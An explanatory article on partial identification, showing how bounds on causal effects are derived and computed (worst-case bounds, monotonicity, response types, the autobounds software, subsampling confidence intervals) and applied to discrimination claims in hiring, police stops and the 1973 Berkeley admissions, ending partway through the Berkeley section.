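# Bounds on causal effects that data cannot pin down, and what they mean for discrimination claims

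## What it means for data not to settle whether race or sex caused an outcome

Partial identification is a way of drawing conclusions from data that cannot determine the exact size of an effect. The analyst reports the range of effect sizes that fit both the data and the assumptions the analyst is willing to make. Economists have used this method to study, for example, how schooling affects wages. In discrimination research, researchers study the effect of race, sex or another sensitive attribute on a decision, such as whom an employer hires or whom a judge releases on bail.

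Bounds suit discrimination claims because a disparity is much easier to measure than its cause. An employer's records may show beyond doubt that the firm hires women less often than men, but not how many of the rejected women would have been hired had they been men. If the whole range of possible effects is below zero, the attribute lowered people's chances of being hired on average, though the exact amount is unknown. If the range runs from a large harm to a large benefit, the records alone support neither side.

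### Defining the effect

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, half of them from members of some group, such as women or a racial minority. The employer hires 150 of the 500 members (30%) and 250 of the 500 nonmembers (50%).

The records show a gap of 20 percentage points. Whether that gap is an effect of membership depends on what "effect" means, which researchers define by stating an estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, before they use any data. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* that applied researchers often skip this step, and that without it nobody can tell whether a study's design works. The estimand here is the average effect of membership on hiring among all 1,000 applicants.

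Potential outcomes make that precise. Each applicant has two of them. Y(1) is 1 if the employer would hire the person as a member and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same thing for that person as a nonmember. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). A rejected member has Y(1) = 0, which the records show, while that person's Y(0) belongs to a world that never happened. Since at most one potential outcome per person is ever visible, half of the numbers that make up the estimand are missing. (Some scholars doubt that race or sex can be a cause at all, given that nobody can assign it; experiments that change the name on a résumé get round this by varying what the employer perceives.)

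A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which. For this employer, it could have arrows from membership to hiring, from membership to holding a high school diploma, and from the diploma to hiring. The diploma is then a mediator, a variable through which membership affects the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that an arrow leaves open whether any effect exists, and that analysts make their real assumptions when they leave arrows out. A structural causal model adds to the graph a function for each variable that generates its value from its causes and unobserved factors. Researchers rarely know these functions, so they have to reason from the graph.

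The graph may also need a hidden common cause, an unrecorded factor that affects two of the variables. The town where an applicant's parents settled could be one. It affects which group a child is likely to belong to, and if some towns have poor schools or few contacts with the employer, it also affects hiring. Group membership and hiring would then be correlated even if the employer ignored membership. Researchers usually mark this link with a two-headed arrow.

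An estimand is point identified when the data and assumptions allow exactly one value for it. It is partially identified when they allow a range of values narrower than the logically possible range. This narrower range, calculated as if the data were unlimited, is called the identified set.

### The range without assumptions

Worst-case bounds come from letting every unobserved potential outcome take its most extreme value. The records show that 150 of the 500 actual members got the job. They don't show how many of the 500 nonmembers would have gotten it as members, so that number could be anything from none to all 500. If all 1,000 applicants were members, the share who would get the job therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.65.

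The same reasoning applies to a world in which all 1,000 are nonmembers. The 250 nonmembers who did get the job count for certain, and somewhere between 0 and 500 of the members join them, which gives a share between 0.25 and 0.75. The average effect is the share hired as members minus the share hired as nonmembers:

- smallest possible value: 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.60
- largest possible value: 0.65 − 0.25 = +0.40

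The interval has width 1 whatever the hiring rates are. The share of applicants who would be hired if all were members is uncertain by the fraction who are nonmembers, here 0.5. The share who would be hired if all were nonmembers is uncertain by the fraction who are members, also 0.5. Those fractions add up to 1 however the applicants divide, so with 900 members and 100 nonmembers the endpoints would move but the width would stay the same. Without the records, the average effect could be anything from −1 to +1, so the records rule out half of that range. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski 1992) gives the same result for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum.

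The interval would contain zero whatever the two hiring rates were. Membership may have made no difference to any applicant. In that case, the 150 members and 250 nonmembers who were hired would have been hired in either group, and everyone else would have been rejected in either group. The effect would be exactly zero, and the records would look just as they do now. The gap in hiring rates would then reflect some other difference between the applicants, perhaps one that goes back to the towns they come from. Even if an employer hired every nonmember and no members, the interval would run from −1 to 0, which still includes zero.

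These bounds are sharp, meaning that they are the narrowest the data and assumptions permit. A wider interval, such as −0.80 to +0.60, would also contain the true effect, but it would include values that the records rule out. No value between −0.60 and +0.40 can be excluded, because for each one there is a possible population that fits the records. The effect is −0.60 if membership helps nobody and harms 600 people, namely the 350 rejected members, who would have been hired as nonmembers, and the 250 successful nonmembers, who would have been rejected as members. The effect is +0.40 if membership harms nobody and helps 400 people, namely the 150 successful members, who would have been rejected as nonmembers, and the 250 rejected nonmembers, who would have been hired as members. Changing the missing outcomes one person at a time gives the values in between, since each change moves the average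 by 0.001.

The economist Charles Manski brought this reasoning into wide use. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, began with a simpler case, a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men and six months later could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 had a home. Any number of the 42 missing men could also have had homes, so the share with a home was between 21/106 and 63/106, or 0.20 to 0.59. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, published in the *American Economic Review*, applied the idea to causal effects. Cooper and colleagues credit the width-one result jointly to that article and to a 1989 work by Robins. Manski thought such simple arithmetic came so late because econometricians had a "historical fixation" on point identification and assumed that bounds would rarely be informative. He published books on the method in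 1995 and 2003, and later researchers extended it to more complicated assumptions and data.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Adjusting for recorded background variables does not narrow the range unless the analyst also makes some assumption. Suppose the records include each applicant's home town. The analyst can compute worst-case bounds for each town and average them, weighting each town by its number of applicants. The bounds have width 1 in every town, so their average also has width 1, and the endpoints are again −0.60 and +0.40.

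Monotonicity is one such assumption. In this example it means that membership never helps anyone get the job, so anyone hired as a member would also have been hired as a nonmember. That rules out the population that gave +0.40, so the upper end of the interval drops to 0. The lower end stays at −0.60, because the population that gave it contained nobody whom membership helped.

The analyst assumed that the effect is not positive for any person; the records did not establish this. The assumption fails if an employer favours members for certain posts, perhaps to meet a diversity target. The interval also still includes zero, so the effect is not sign-identified, meaning that its identified set does not lie wholly on one side of zero. Whether monotonicity is credible depends on the setting. Manski thought it might be warranted in a comparison of chemotherapy with a placebo, if doctors could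 be confident that the drug never shortens a life.

A much stronger assumption is that nothing else affects both membership and hiring. Members and nonmembers are then alike in everything that matters to the employer except membership and its consequences. Members would therefore have been hired at the nonmembers' rate of 50% had they been nonmembers, and nonmembers would have been hired at the members' rate of 30% had they been members. The interval narrows to a single value, 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so the effect equals the raw gap. This is called point identification.

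The earlier intervals already contained that value, so the records could not have contradicted the assumption that selected it. Manski notes that without other prior information, the data cannot refute an assumption of this kind.

An analyst can also take a position between these two, accepting that hidden causes exist but doubting that they are strong. Suppose the analyst allows each missing hiring rate to differ by at most 10 percentage points from the rate implied by the no-hidden-cause assumption. Then between 40% and 60% of members would have been hired as nonmembers, and between 20% and 40% of nonmembers would have been hired as members. The average effect lies between −0.30 and −0.10, entirely below zero. The 10 points are a sensitivity parameter, a limit on how far an assumption may fail. At 20 points, the interval reaches zero. The dispute is then about whether hidden differences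 between the groups could plausibly be that large, which people who know the applicants and the labour market can at least argue about.

Expert knowledge can also narrow the interval through other assumptions. Cooper and colleagues simulated data on whether going to college makes people vote, with a true effect of 0.13 and a hidden common cause. The records included the parents' social and economic status. A standard comparison of people with similar parents gave 0.72, more than five times the true effect, and the worst-case interval was −0.16 to 0.84. Cooper and colleagues then assumed only that people with better-off parents would be at least as likely to vote, on average, whether or not they went to college. Under this assumption the interval became 0.10 to 0.84, which is still very wide but shows that the effect is positive and, unlike the standard estimate, contains the true value. They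 could choose the assumption because the data were simulated, and they warn that real studies should base such restrictions on subject knowledge and preferably state them in advance.

Litigation gives experts a reason to choose the assumptions that help their side. Two experts with the same hiring records, one assuming no hidden common cause and the other refusing to, can both reason correctly and reach different conclusions. Manski called research that degenerates into this kind of advocacy "forensic" social science. Reporting the range of possible effects under no assumptions, then under progressively stronger ones, at least shows which assumption each conclusion needs.

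### Why more applicants do not help

The bounds so far would be just as wide with a million applicants. Sampling error is a separate problem. If the 1,000 applicants are a sample from a larger pool, the hiring rates in that pool may differ somewhat from 30% and 50%. Manski separates the two problems by asking what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Any uncertainty that would remain is a problem of identification, which a larger sample of the same kind cannot reduce.

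In the hiring example, sampling error is by far the smaller problem. With 1,000 applicants, it adds about 0.03 to each end of the worst-case interval at the usual 95% level, widening it from [−0.60, +0.40] to roughly [−0.63, +0.43]. With 100,000 applicants, it adds only about 0.003, but the interval is still about 1 wide. Cooper and colleagues found a similar pattern in their voting example, where sampling error widened the interval [−0.16, 0.84] by only 0.02 on each side.

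Research reports usually print only one of the two kinds of uncertainty, so readers may take it to cover everything that could be wrong with an estimate. An analyst who assumes no hidden common cause would give the effect as −0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.26 to −0.14. That interval is well below zero, but it accounts only for sampling error. However many applicants there are, it does not account for the possibility that the groups differ in some unrecorded way.

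It helps to have different data, such as a record of the missing factor or results from an experiment that varies the attribute an employer perceives. The bounds mean the same thing in problems with more variables than this one, but a computer has to find them.

### Total, direct and individual effects

The average effect computed so far is a total effect, which includes everything that follows from membership by any route. If membership makes people less likely to hold a diploma, and the employer wants diplomas, the jobs they lose for that reason count. Many legal disputes are about something narrower. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, observes that the parties in hiring cases are not litigating the effect of sex or race on qualifications. He quotes a US appeals court, which described the central question as "whether the employer would have taken the same action" if the employee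 had been of a different race and everything else had stayed the same. This question concerns the direct effect, the part of the attribute's effect that does not pass through a named mediator.

Very different direct effects can produce the same hiring rates. In each of the invented processes below, the employer hires 30% of members and 50% of nonmembers. With no hidden common cause, the total effect of membership is −0.20.

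| How the employer decides | Share with diploma: members, nonmembers | Hired with diploma: members, nonmembers | Hired without diploma: members, nonmembers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By diploma only | 1/3, 2/3 | 70%, 70% | 10%, 10% | 0 |
| By membership only | 1/3, 2/3 | 30%, 50% | 30%, 50% | −0.20 |
| By diploma, but a member's diploma counts for less | 1/2, 2/3 | 50%, 70% | 10%, 10% | −0.13 |

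Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point with two imaginary university admission processes. Both have a 14-point gap between men and women, but only one takes sex into account. Someone with the diploma records could tell the processes in the table apart by comparing members and nonmembers who hold diplomas, as long as no hidden common cause links the diploma to hiring. If a talent for making a good impression helps people both at school and in interviews, members and nonmembers with diplomas may differ in that talent, and the data then give only a range for the direct effect too.

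The last row also shows why "direct effect" needs a more careful definition. Membership lowers the hiring rate by 20 percentage points among people with a diploma and has no effect among people without one. Pearl calls the effect with the mediator held at one chosen value for everybody a controlled direct effect, and here there are two of them, 0 and −0.20. The natural direct effect instead leaves each person's mediator at the value it would have had anyway. It is the mean of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0), where M(0) is the diploma status a person would have as a nonmember. This is the effect of an employer treating nonmembers' applications as if they came from members, with nothing else about them changed. Two thirds of nonmembers hold diplomas, so their hiring rate would fall from 50% to about 37%, which gives the −0.13. Pearl regards this as a literal translation of the court's criterion. It is also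 harder to learn than a controlled direct effect, because it concerns the same person under two conditions at once, and standard experiments generally cannot identify it without further assumptions.

American law separates disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct effect. They match disparate impact to disparities that run through mediators and to spurious disparities, which come from common causes. A claim of disparate impact may therefore rest on part of the raw gap that group membership did not cause. European Union law makes a similar distinction. As *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains, an employer can justify indirect discrimination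 if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but it can justify direct discrimination only in a few narrow exceptions. How much of a gap is direct can therefore matter a great deal to the parties, even when they agree on its total size.

A direct effect of zero does not rule out discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court found discrimination in a company's requirement that employees have a high school diploma to transfer between jobs. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) describes how the rule treated Black and white employees with the same schooling identically, yet shut out Black employees who could do the work but lacked a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. The paper also reports an experiment in which real hiring managers rated résumés. Ratings hardly differed when résumés with distinctively Black names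 had the same work histories as those with white names. When the Black-named résumés instead had the sparser work histories that earlier hiring discrimination would have produced, they scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the white-named ones. The paper calls this larger gap "total discrimination", meaning a gap between equally qualified people. It differs from a total effect because it depends on what the researcher counts as equally qualified.

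Some claims concern one person. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read the ban on sex discrimination in employment as protecting the individual employee rather than a class, according to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County*. The test, quoted in National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For a rejected member, the question is whether that person's own Y(0) is 1. Under Section 1981, a related civil rights statute, the plaintiff has to prove that race made such a difference.

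An average effect is a poor guide to whether membership caused a particular person's outcome, even if there is no hidden common cause and the average effect is exactly −0.20. Membership might harm 200 of the 1,000 applicants and help none. It might also harm 500 and help 300, if the employer prefers nonmembers for some posts and members for others. Both populations have the same average and, up to sampling error, produce the same records, so the number of people who lose a job because of their membership could be anywhere from 200 to 500. Narrowing it to 200 requires the further assumption that membership never helps anyone, and even then the records do not show which rejected members would have been hired as nonmembers.

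## How bounds are computed from data and assumptions

The worst-case interval in the hiring example took only a few lines of arithmetic because the records held two variables. A mediator, several hidden causes or records that leave some people out make it much harder to see which missing outcomes would push the effect to its extremes. Researchers therefore turn the search into an optimisation problem. They list every possible kind of person, treat the share of each kind as an unknown, and look for the shares that make the effect as small or as large as possible while still matching the data.

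### Response types

A response type, also called a principal stratum, is a class of units defined by how they would respond to each value of their causes. If group membership is the only relevant cause of hiring, there are four types of applicant: those who would get the job whether or not they were members, those who would not get it in either case, those who would get it only as members, and those who would get it only as nonmembers.

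Two types fit every record in the hiring example:

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Types that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Members who got the job | 0.15 | hired either way, helped |
| Members who did not | 0.35 | hired neither way, hurt |
| Nonmembers who got the job | 0.25 | hired either way, hurt |
| Nonmembers who did not | 0.25 | hired neither way, helped |

Y(1) − Y(0) is 1 for applicants whom membership helps, −1 for applicants whom it hurts, and 0 for everyone else. The average effect is therefore the share helped minus the share hurt. It is largest when as many applicants are helped as the table allows and none are hurt, which gives 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. It is smallest when as many are hurt as the table allows and none are helped, which gives −(0.35 + 0.25) = −0.60. These are the same endpoints as before.

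Assumptions can also be written as equations in these shares. Under monotonicity, the helped share is zero. If nothing else affects both membership and hiring, each of the four types makes up the same share of members as of nonmembers.

Hidden causes such as an applicant's home town, family contacts and interest in the job may vary in endless ways, but they matter here only because they determine whether the applicant is a member and which of the four types the applicant belongs to. That makes eight combinations, and applicants with the same combination are interchangeable for any question about membership and hiring. Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings*. If the recorded variables in a causal graph take finitely many values, an analyst can replace the hidden causes with ones that have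 finitely many states, without ruling out any factual or counterfactual probabilities that were possible before.

The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no outcome has 4 response types with one yes-or-no cause, 16 with two and 256 with three.

### The linear case: experiments with an instrument

In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used response types to bound effects in experiments where people do not always follow their assigned treatment. Their method needs an instrument, a factor that is as good as random, influences the treatment, and affects the outcome only through the treatment.

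Cooper and colleagues apply the idea to a 2006 experiment in Michigan. Researchers sent randomly chosen voters a letter warning that their neighbours would learn who had voted in the August primary. Two political scientists later used the data to ask whether voting is a habit, meaning that voting in August makes a person more likely to vote in November. People who vote in primaries probably care more about politics, so comparing them with people who stayed at home would not answer the question. The randomly assigned letter can serve as the instrument.

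People can respond to the letter in four ways. Some vote in August with or without it, some stay at home either way, some vote only if they get it, and some, at least in theory, vote only if they do not. A person's November vote can also respond to voting in August in four ways, as in the hiring example. Together these make 16 types, whose unknown shares add up to 1.

The data give eight probabilities: the shares of people who voted in both elections, only in August, only in November, or in neither, measured separately for those who got a letter and those who didn't. Because the researchers chose the recipients at random, both groups contain the same mix of types, so each probability is the sum of four of the 16 unknown shares. For example, people who voted both times without a letter must be of types that vote in August either regardless of the letter or only without it, and that would vote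 in November after voting in August. The average effect is the sum of the shares of the four types that August voting helps, minus the sum for the four it hurts.

A linear programme is an optimisation problem in which unknowns are only added and subtracted. Computers solve these problems quickly, and the smallest and largest values they find are the sharp bounds.

Cooper and colleagues assume that the letter kept nobody from voting in August. The average effect of voting in August on voting in November then lies between −0.520 and +0.397. Their software returns one possible population for each end of the interval, which helps to explain why the interval is so wide. The letter changed the August behaviour of only 8.3% of people, so the experiment cannot show how a different choice in August would have affected the other 91.7%. One group, 52% of the total, stayed at home in August and voted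 in November. In the upper-end population, these people would have voted in November whatever they did in August, but in the lower-end population, voting in August would have put all of them off voting in November. A researcher who finds that absurd can limit the share of people who would react this way and compute the bounds again.

The data give a single value for the average effect only for the 8.3%, and only if the letter affected November turnout solely by getting people to vote in August. This assumption could fail if some recipients still remembered the letter three months later. Cooper and colleagues recomputed the bounds while letting the assumption fail for a growing share of people. Once that share passed slightly more than 1%, the sign of the effect was no longer certain.

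If no mix of types satisfies all the equations, at least one assumption is false. Duarte and colleagues simulated an experiment in which some people did the opposite of what they were assigned, then analysed it as if there were no such people. Their software reported that no population fitted the data and assumptions. The standard estimator for such experiments showed no sign of a problem, and its estimate of −0.74 was about twice the true effect of −0.36.

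### A worked example: police stops

*Quantifying Discrimination in Contaminated Data with Automatic Causal Bounds* (Knox, 2021) uses police stops to show how bounds work when records leave people out. Police record the race of civilians they stop, but nobody records the race of those they let pass. Another source, such as traffic sensors, may give the total number of encounters.

Suppose police stop the civilian in 10% of encounters, and half of the people they stop belong to a racial minority and half are white. Then 5% of all encounters end in a stop of a minority civilian and 5% in a stop of a white civilian. The estimand is the share of encounters that would lead to a stop if every civilian were from the minority, minus the share that would if every civilian were white.

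Encounters have four response types. In a never-stop encounter, police let the person go whatever their race. In an always-stop encounter, such as an armed robbery in progress, they stop anyone. In an anti-minority stop, they would stop a minority civilian but not a white one. In an anti-white stop, they would stop a white civilian but not a minority one. The effect of race on stops is the share of encounters that are anti-minority stops minus the share that are anti-white stops.

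The example assumes that there are no anti-white stops and that the civilian's race is unrelated to the type of encounter. The second assumption is strong, and it fails if, for instance, minority civilians more often drive through districts where officers stop nearly everyone.

Let q be the minority share of encounters, a the share of always-stop encounters and m the share of anti-minority stops. Police stop white civilians only in always-stop encounters, and they stop minority civilians in both kinds, so

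- (1 − q) × a = 0.05
- q × (a + m) = 0.05

Solving for m gives the effect: m = 0.05/q − 0.05/(1 − q).

If minority civilians make up 30% of encounters, police stop 0.05/0.30 = 16.7% of them and 0.05/0.70 = 7.1% of white civilians. The effect of race on being stopped is 9.5 percentage points, so about 57% of the stops of minority civilians (0.095/0.167) would not have happened if the civilian had been white.

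Usually nobody knows q exactly. The effect falls as q rises:

| Minority share of encounters | Stop rate, minority civilians | Stop rate, white civilians | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 0.133 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 0.095 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 0.042 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

If experts agree only that q is between 25% and 40%, the effect lies between about 0.042 and 0.133. The upper bound is about three times the lower, but both are above zero, so under the assumptions police stop some people because of their race.

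With no information about q, the effect could be anything from 0 to 0.947. It is 0.947 if minority civilians make up only 5% of encounters and police stop every one of them, and 0 if minority civilians make up half of encounters. A share above one half would mean that police stop white civilians at a higher rate, which requires anti-white stops.

If the experts' range for q is right, dropping the assumption that there are no anti-white stops does not change the bounds on the effect, because race is unrelated to the type of encounter and the effect is the difference between the two stop rates. Dropping it does change the bounds on the number of encounters in which race decides the outcome. If q is 30%, anti-minority stops could then be anywhere from 9.5% to 16.7% of encounters, with anti-white stops offsetting any excess over 9.5%.

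Stopping equal numbers of minority and white civilians is evidence that race makes no difference to a police department's stops only if its officers also encounter the two groups in equal numbers. Knox finds the same hidden assumption in a 2019 article by Johnson and colleagues that reported no evidence of a disparity against Black or Hispanic people in fatal police shootings. The data covered only people whom police had killed. Knox notes that, with such data, the effect of race on being killed could be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the article's estimates implied a population half minority and half white. Johnson and colleagues later retracted the article.

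### Why some problems are hard

In the stop example, the equations multiply two unknowns, q and m, so the problem is a polynomial programme rather than a linear one. The product arises because the records cover only some people. Products of unknowns can also arise, for example, when the estimand concerns a subgroup of unknown size, such as the people who respond to a letter. Such an estimand involves division, which an analyst can rewrite as multiplication.

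Products of probabilities also appear when a graph has independent hidden causes. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Distributions*, consider three yes-or-no variables in a chain, where one hidden cause affects the first two variables and an independent one affects the last two. Each hidden cause needs up to 32 states to represent every possibility. The probability of any pair of their states is the product of the two states' probabilities, so each observed probability can be a sum of as many as 1,024 products. Merging the hidden causes into one with 32 states would make the problem linear again, but it would also let the first and last variables share a hidden cause. The graph rules that out, so the resulting bounds could be wider than necessary.

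In a linear programme, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. A polynomial programme can have many such solutions, some much better than others, and software that improves its answer step by step can get stuck at a poor one. It then misses the most extreme populations and reports an interval that is too narrow. In a discrimination case, an analyst could then declare the effect negative when the data also allow zero. Searching everywhere avoids this, but the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Polynomial programmes are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

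### How autobounds works

Duarte and colleagues wrote a Python package, autobounds, for this problem. The user supplies an estimand, a causal graph, any further assumptions and the data. The software writes out the polynomial programme, removes unnecessary unknowns, and solves what remains by branch and bound.

To find the lower end of an interval, the software first tries some populations that fit the data. Suppose the lowest effect it finds is −0.10. The lower end must then be −0.10 or less. The software next divides the possible populations into regions and, in each one, minimises a simple linear formula that is never higher than the complicated formula for the effect. If the minimum in one region is −0.05, no population there has an effect below −0.05, so the software discards the region. If the minimum in the remaining region is −0.18, the lower end lies between −0.18 and −0.10. The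 software divides that region again, and the gap shrinks because the linear formulas fit the smaller pieces more closely. It finds the upper end in the same way.

A user can stop the software at any point and still get valid bounds. In this example, it would report −0.18 as the lower end, which may be too low but cannot be too high. The software also reports how loose the interval might be. If it reports [−0.18, 0.32] and has found populations with effects from −0.10 to 0.30, the reported interval is 0.50 wide and the sharp one is at least 0.40 wide, so the reported interval is at most 25% wider than necessary.

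Duarte and colleagues tested autobounds on problems for which other researchers had already derived formulas, including one with selected records and one with a mismeasured outcome. It reached the known answers within seconds. In another test, some people's treatment and outcome were both missing, and whether an outcome was missing depended on the outcome itself. The widely used worst-case bounds were −0.72 to 0.40. Autobounds gave a single value, −0.25, because it used information in the causal graph that the worst-case bounds ignore. Statisticians had proved in 2016 that this was possible, but the result was not widely known.

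Cooper and colleagues write that some problems may still be intractable for the software, although they say this is not typical in applied work. Duarte and colleagues point out that in a nonlinear problem, some values between the two bounds may be impossible. For example, an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 could in principle have a gap around zero, which readers could not detect from the endpoints alone.

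### Background variables and continuous outcomes

The original autobounds software handled only variables with a limited number of values. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues extended it to handle variables such as age, income and wages, which real records often include.

If a background variable has only a few values, the software computes bounds for each value and averages them, as with the home towns in the hiring example. Cooper and colleagues prove that the averaged bounds are still sharp if the variable comes first in the causal order and the estimand is an average over the groups. Averaging does not narrow worst-case bounds, but it can narrow the bounds in an instrument problem, where different constraints may determine the bounds in different groups.

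With many background variables, most combinations of their values occur only once or not at all. In that case, the software fits a statistical model that predicts each person's treatment and outcome from these variables, sorts people with similar predictions into bins, computes bounds within each bin, and averages them. This is an approximation whose quality depends on the model and the number of bins, and Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the bounds are sharp.

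A continuous outcome may have no maximum, in which case a single missing value could make the average arbitrarily large. Even when the limits are known, there are infinitely many response types. The software therefore cuts the outcome into bins, five by default, and bounds the share of people who would reach each bin or a higher one with and without the treatment. It combines these shares using the lowest value in each bin for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound, so any error makes the bounds too wide rather than too narrow. In a simulated example with a true effect of 0.113, the exact bounds were −0.34 and 0.66, and the bounds with ten bins were −0.39 and 0.71. *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* takes another approach to instrument problems. According to the paper, a programme of the kind Balke and Pearl used can become intractable when there are many background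 variables.

### Formulas and random sampling

Autobounds computes numerical bounds for one dataset and must be rerun for each new one. A formula is more convenient when someone can derive it. In the stop example, if s is the stop rate and r is the minority share of stops, the effect is s × r/q − s × (1 − r)/(1 − q). Anyone can apply this formula to another city with a calculator, and it shows why q matters so much.

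Balke and Pearl's method derives such formulas automatically for linear problems. A general algebraic method exists for polynomial problems too, but Duarte and colleagues note that its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. The algebraic method has to cover every possible dataset, whereas a numerical search can ignore possibilities that the actual data rule out. For nonlinear problems, researchers have mostly derived formulas one at a time, as they did for police use of force.

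Zhang and colleagues use random sampling instead. They give each hidden cause a fixed, finite number of states, as in the three-variable example, and start with a prior, a probability distribution over the share of people in each state and how each state affects behaviour. The computer then alternates between two steps. It assigns each person a hidden state that fits that person's records, then draws new shares and response rules that fit those assignments. Each round produces a complete population, which gives one value for the effect. After thousands of rounds, the range of these values approximates the bounds. With unlimited data and enough rounds, it converges to the sharp bounds.

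In one test with 10,000 simulated observations and an instrument, the sampled range matched the known sharp bounds of 0.147 and 0.662 on a probability whose true value was 0.395. In another, Zhang and colleagues selectively removed patients from the data of a large trial of stroke treatments to imitate a hidden common cause. According to the full trial, patients given aspirin alone would average 1.34 on a recovery scale from 0 to 3. The sampled range was 1.26 to 1.47 when the hidden causes were kept separate, and much wider, 1.11 to 1.81, when they were merged into one.

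Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended the method to combinations of ordinary records and experiments. Sampling avoids the polynomial programme, which can take exponentially long to solve, but the range will be too narrow if the computer rarely draws extreme populations. Autobounds instead gives a range that is too wide when a user stops it early.

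The spread of the sampled values depends partly on the prior, because populations that fit the data equally well keep the relative weights the prior gave them. If the bounds run from −0.3 to 0.1 and 90% of the sampled values are negative, a different prior could reverse those proportions with the same records. The 90% is therefore not evidence that the effect is probably negative.

### Confidence intervals for bounds

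All of these methods start from observed proportions, which vary from sample to sample. Analysts who want a confidence interval must first decide whether it should contain the whole identified set or the true value of the effect, two targets that Guido Imbens and Charles Manski distinguished in 2004.

A confidence interval for the true effect can be somewhat narrower than one for the whole identified set. The true effect cannot be near both ends of the set at once, and if it is near the lower end, only an error at that end can exclude it. The analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%. In the hiring example, this extends each end of the worst-case interval by about 0.025 instead of 0.030. Cooper and colleagues use the wider interval, for the whole set.

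The margin is often harder to calculate than this, because a bound may be the largest or smallest of several formulas. In Balke and Pearl's solution to the instrument problem, the lower bound on the average effect is the largest of eight expressions. Suppose a lower bound is the larger of two quantities, both of which are really 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The estimated bound is the higher of the two estimates, which will be about 0.111 on average if the errors are independent. The estimated lower bound is therefore too high on average, and the interval is too narrow.

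The bootstrap, a common way to measure sampling error, can make this worse. The analyst draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time, as if the original sample were the population. If the two tied quantities came out as 0.13 and 0.09 in the sample, the bootstrap treats the first as clearly larger. When Cooper and colleagues simulated an instrument problem with near ties of this kind, bootstrap intervals contained the true bounds much less often than they should have.

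The original autobounds avoided the problem by allowing the population proportions to differ from the observed ones. If 11.3% of a sample of 1,000 fell into some category, for example, the software allowed any population share between 7.3% and 16.3%. It did this for all the categories at once and reported the most extreme bounds. These bounds were safe but wider than necessary, since the sample is unlikely to be wrong in the worst possible way in every category.

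Cooper and colleagues replaced this with subsampling. The software draws many smaller samples from the data without replacement, by default 100 records out of 1,000, and recomputes the bounds for each. Each is a real sample from the population, unlike a bootstrap sample. The software measures how much these bounds differ from the full dataset's and scales the differences down because the full dataset is larger.

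In the simulation, the true bounds were −0.33 and 0.56, an interval 0.89 wide. With 1,000 observations, the old method gave confidence intervals that averaged 1.35 wide and always contained the true bounds. Subsampling gave intervals that averaged 0.99 wide and contained them 94.3% of the time, close to the intended 95%. It cut the width due to sampling error from 0.46 to 0.10. The reduction ranged from 3.8-fold to 7.1-fold across all comparisons. The improvement matters most when one bound is close to zero.

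In the stop example, the usual methods are enough because each end of the interval comes from a single formula with q fixed at 25% or 40%. If the records cover 10,000 encounters, sampling error widens the interval from [0.042, 0.133] to about [0.03, 0.15], which is still above zero.

Subsampling can perform poorly with 100 observations or fewer, and Cooper and colleagues do not prove that it works for every population. Their software also treats records as independent, but police records usually are not, since one officer or precinct may account for many of them. Confidence intervals that ignore this dependence can be much too narrow.

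## Berkeley graduate admissions, 1973: a hidden cause of department choice and admission

The University of California, Berkeley, decided 12,763 applications for graduate study for autumn 1973. It admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). The statistician Peter Bickel recalled in an interview, *A Random Walk with Drift* (2011), that Eugene Hammel, an anthropologist and associate dean, worried that the government would cut the university's funding over the gap. Some later accounts, including *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021), say that the university was sued. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975), the article that made the case famous, mentions only allegations of bias and the risk of losing federal research money.

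A hidden cause linking group membership itself to the decision is less of a worry here than in the hiring example, because hardly anything that affects admission to graduate school also affects whether a child is born male or female. If the men and women who chose to apply to Berkeley were otherwise comparable, the total effect of sex on admission was the gap of about 10 percentage points. The argument has been about how much of that effect was direct and how much came from the departments that men and women applied to.

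### The gap within departments

If men and women had been equally likely to get in, the university would have admitted about 277 more women than it did. Departments made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the gap. Of the 101 departments, 16 had no female applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64 men.

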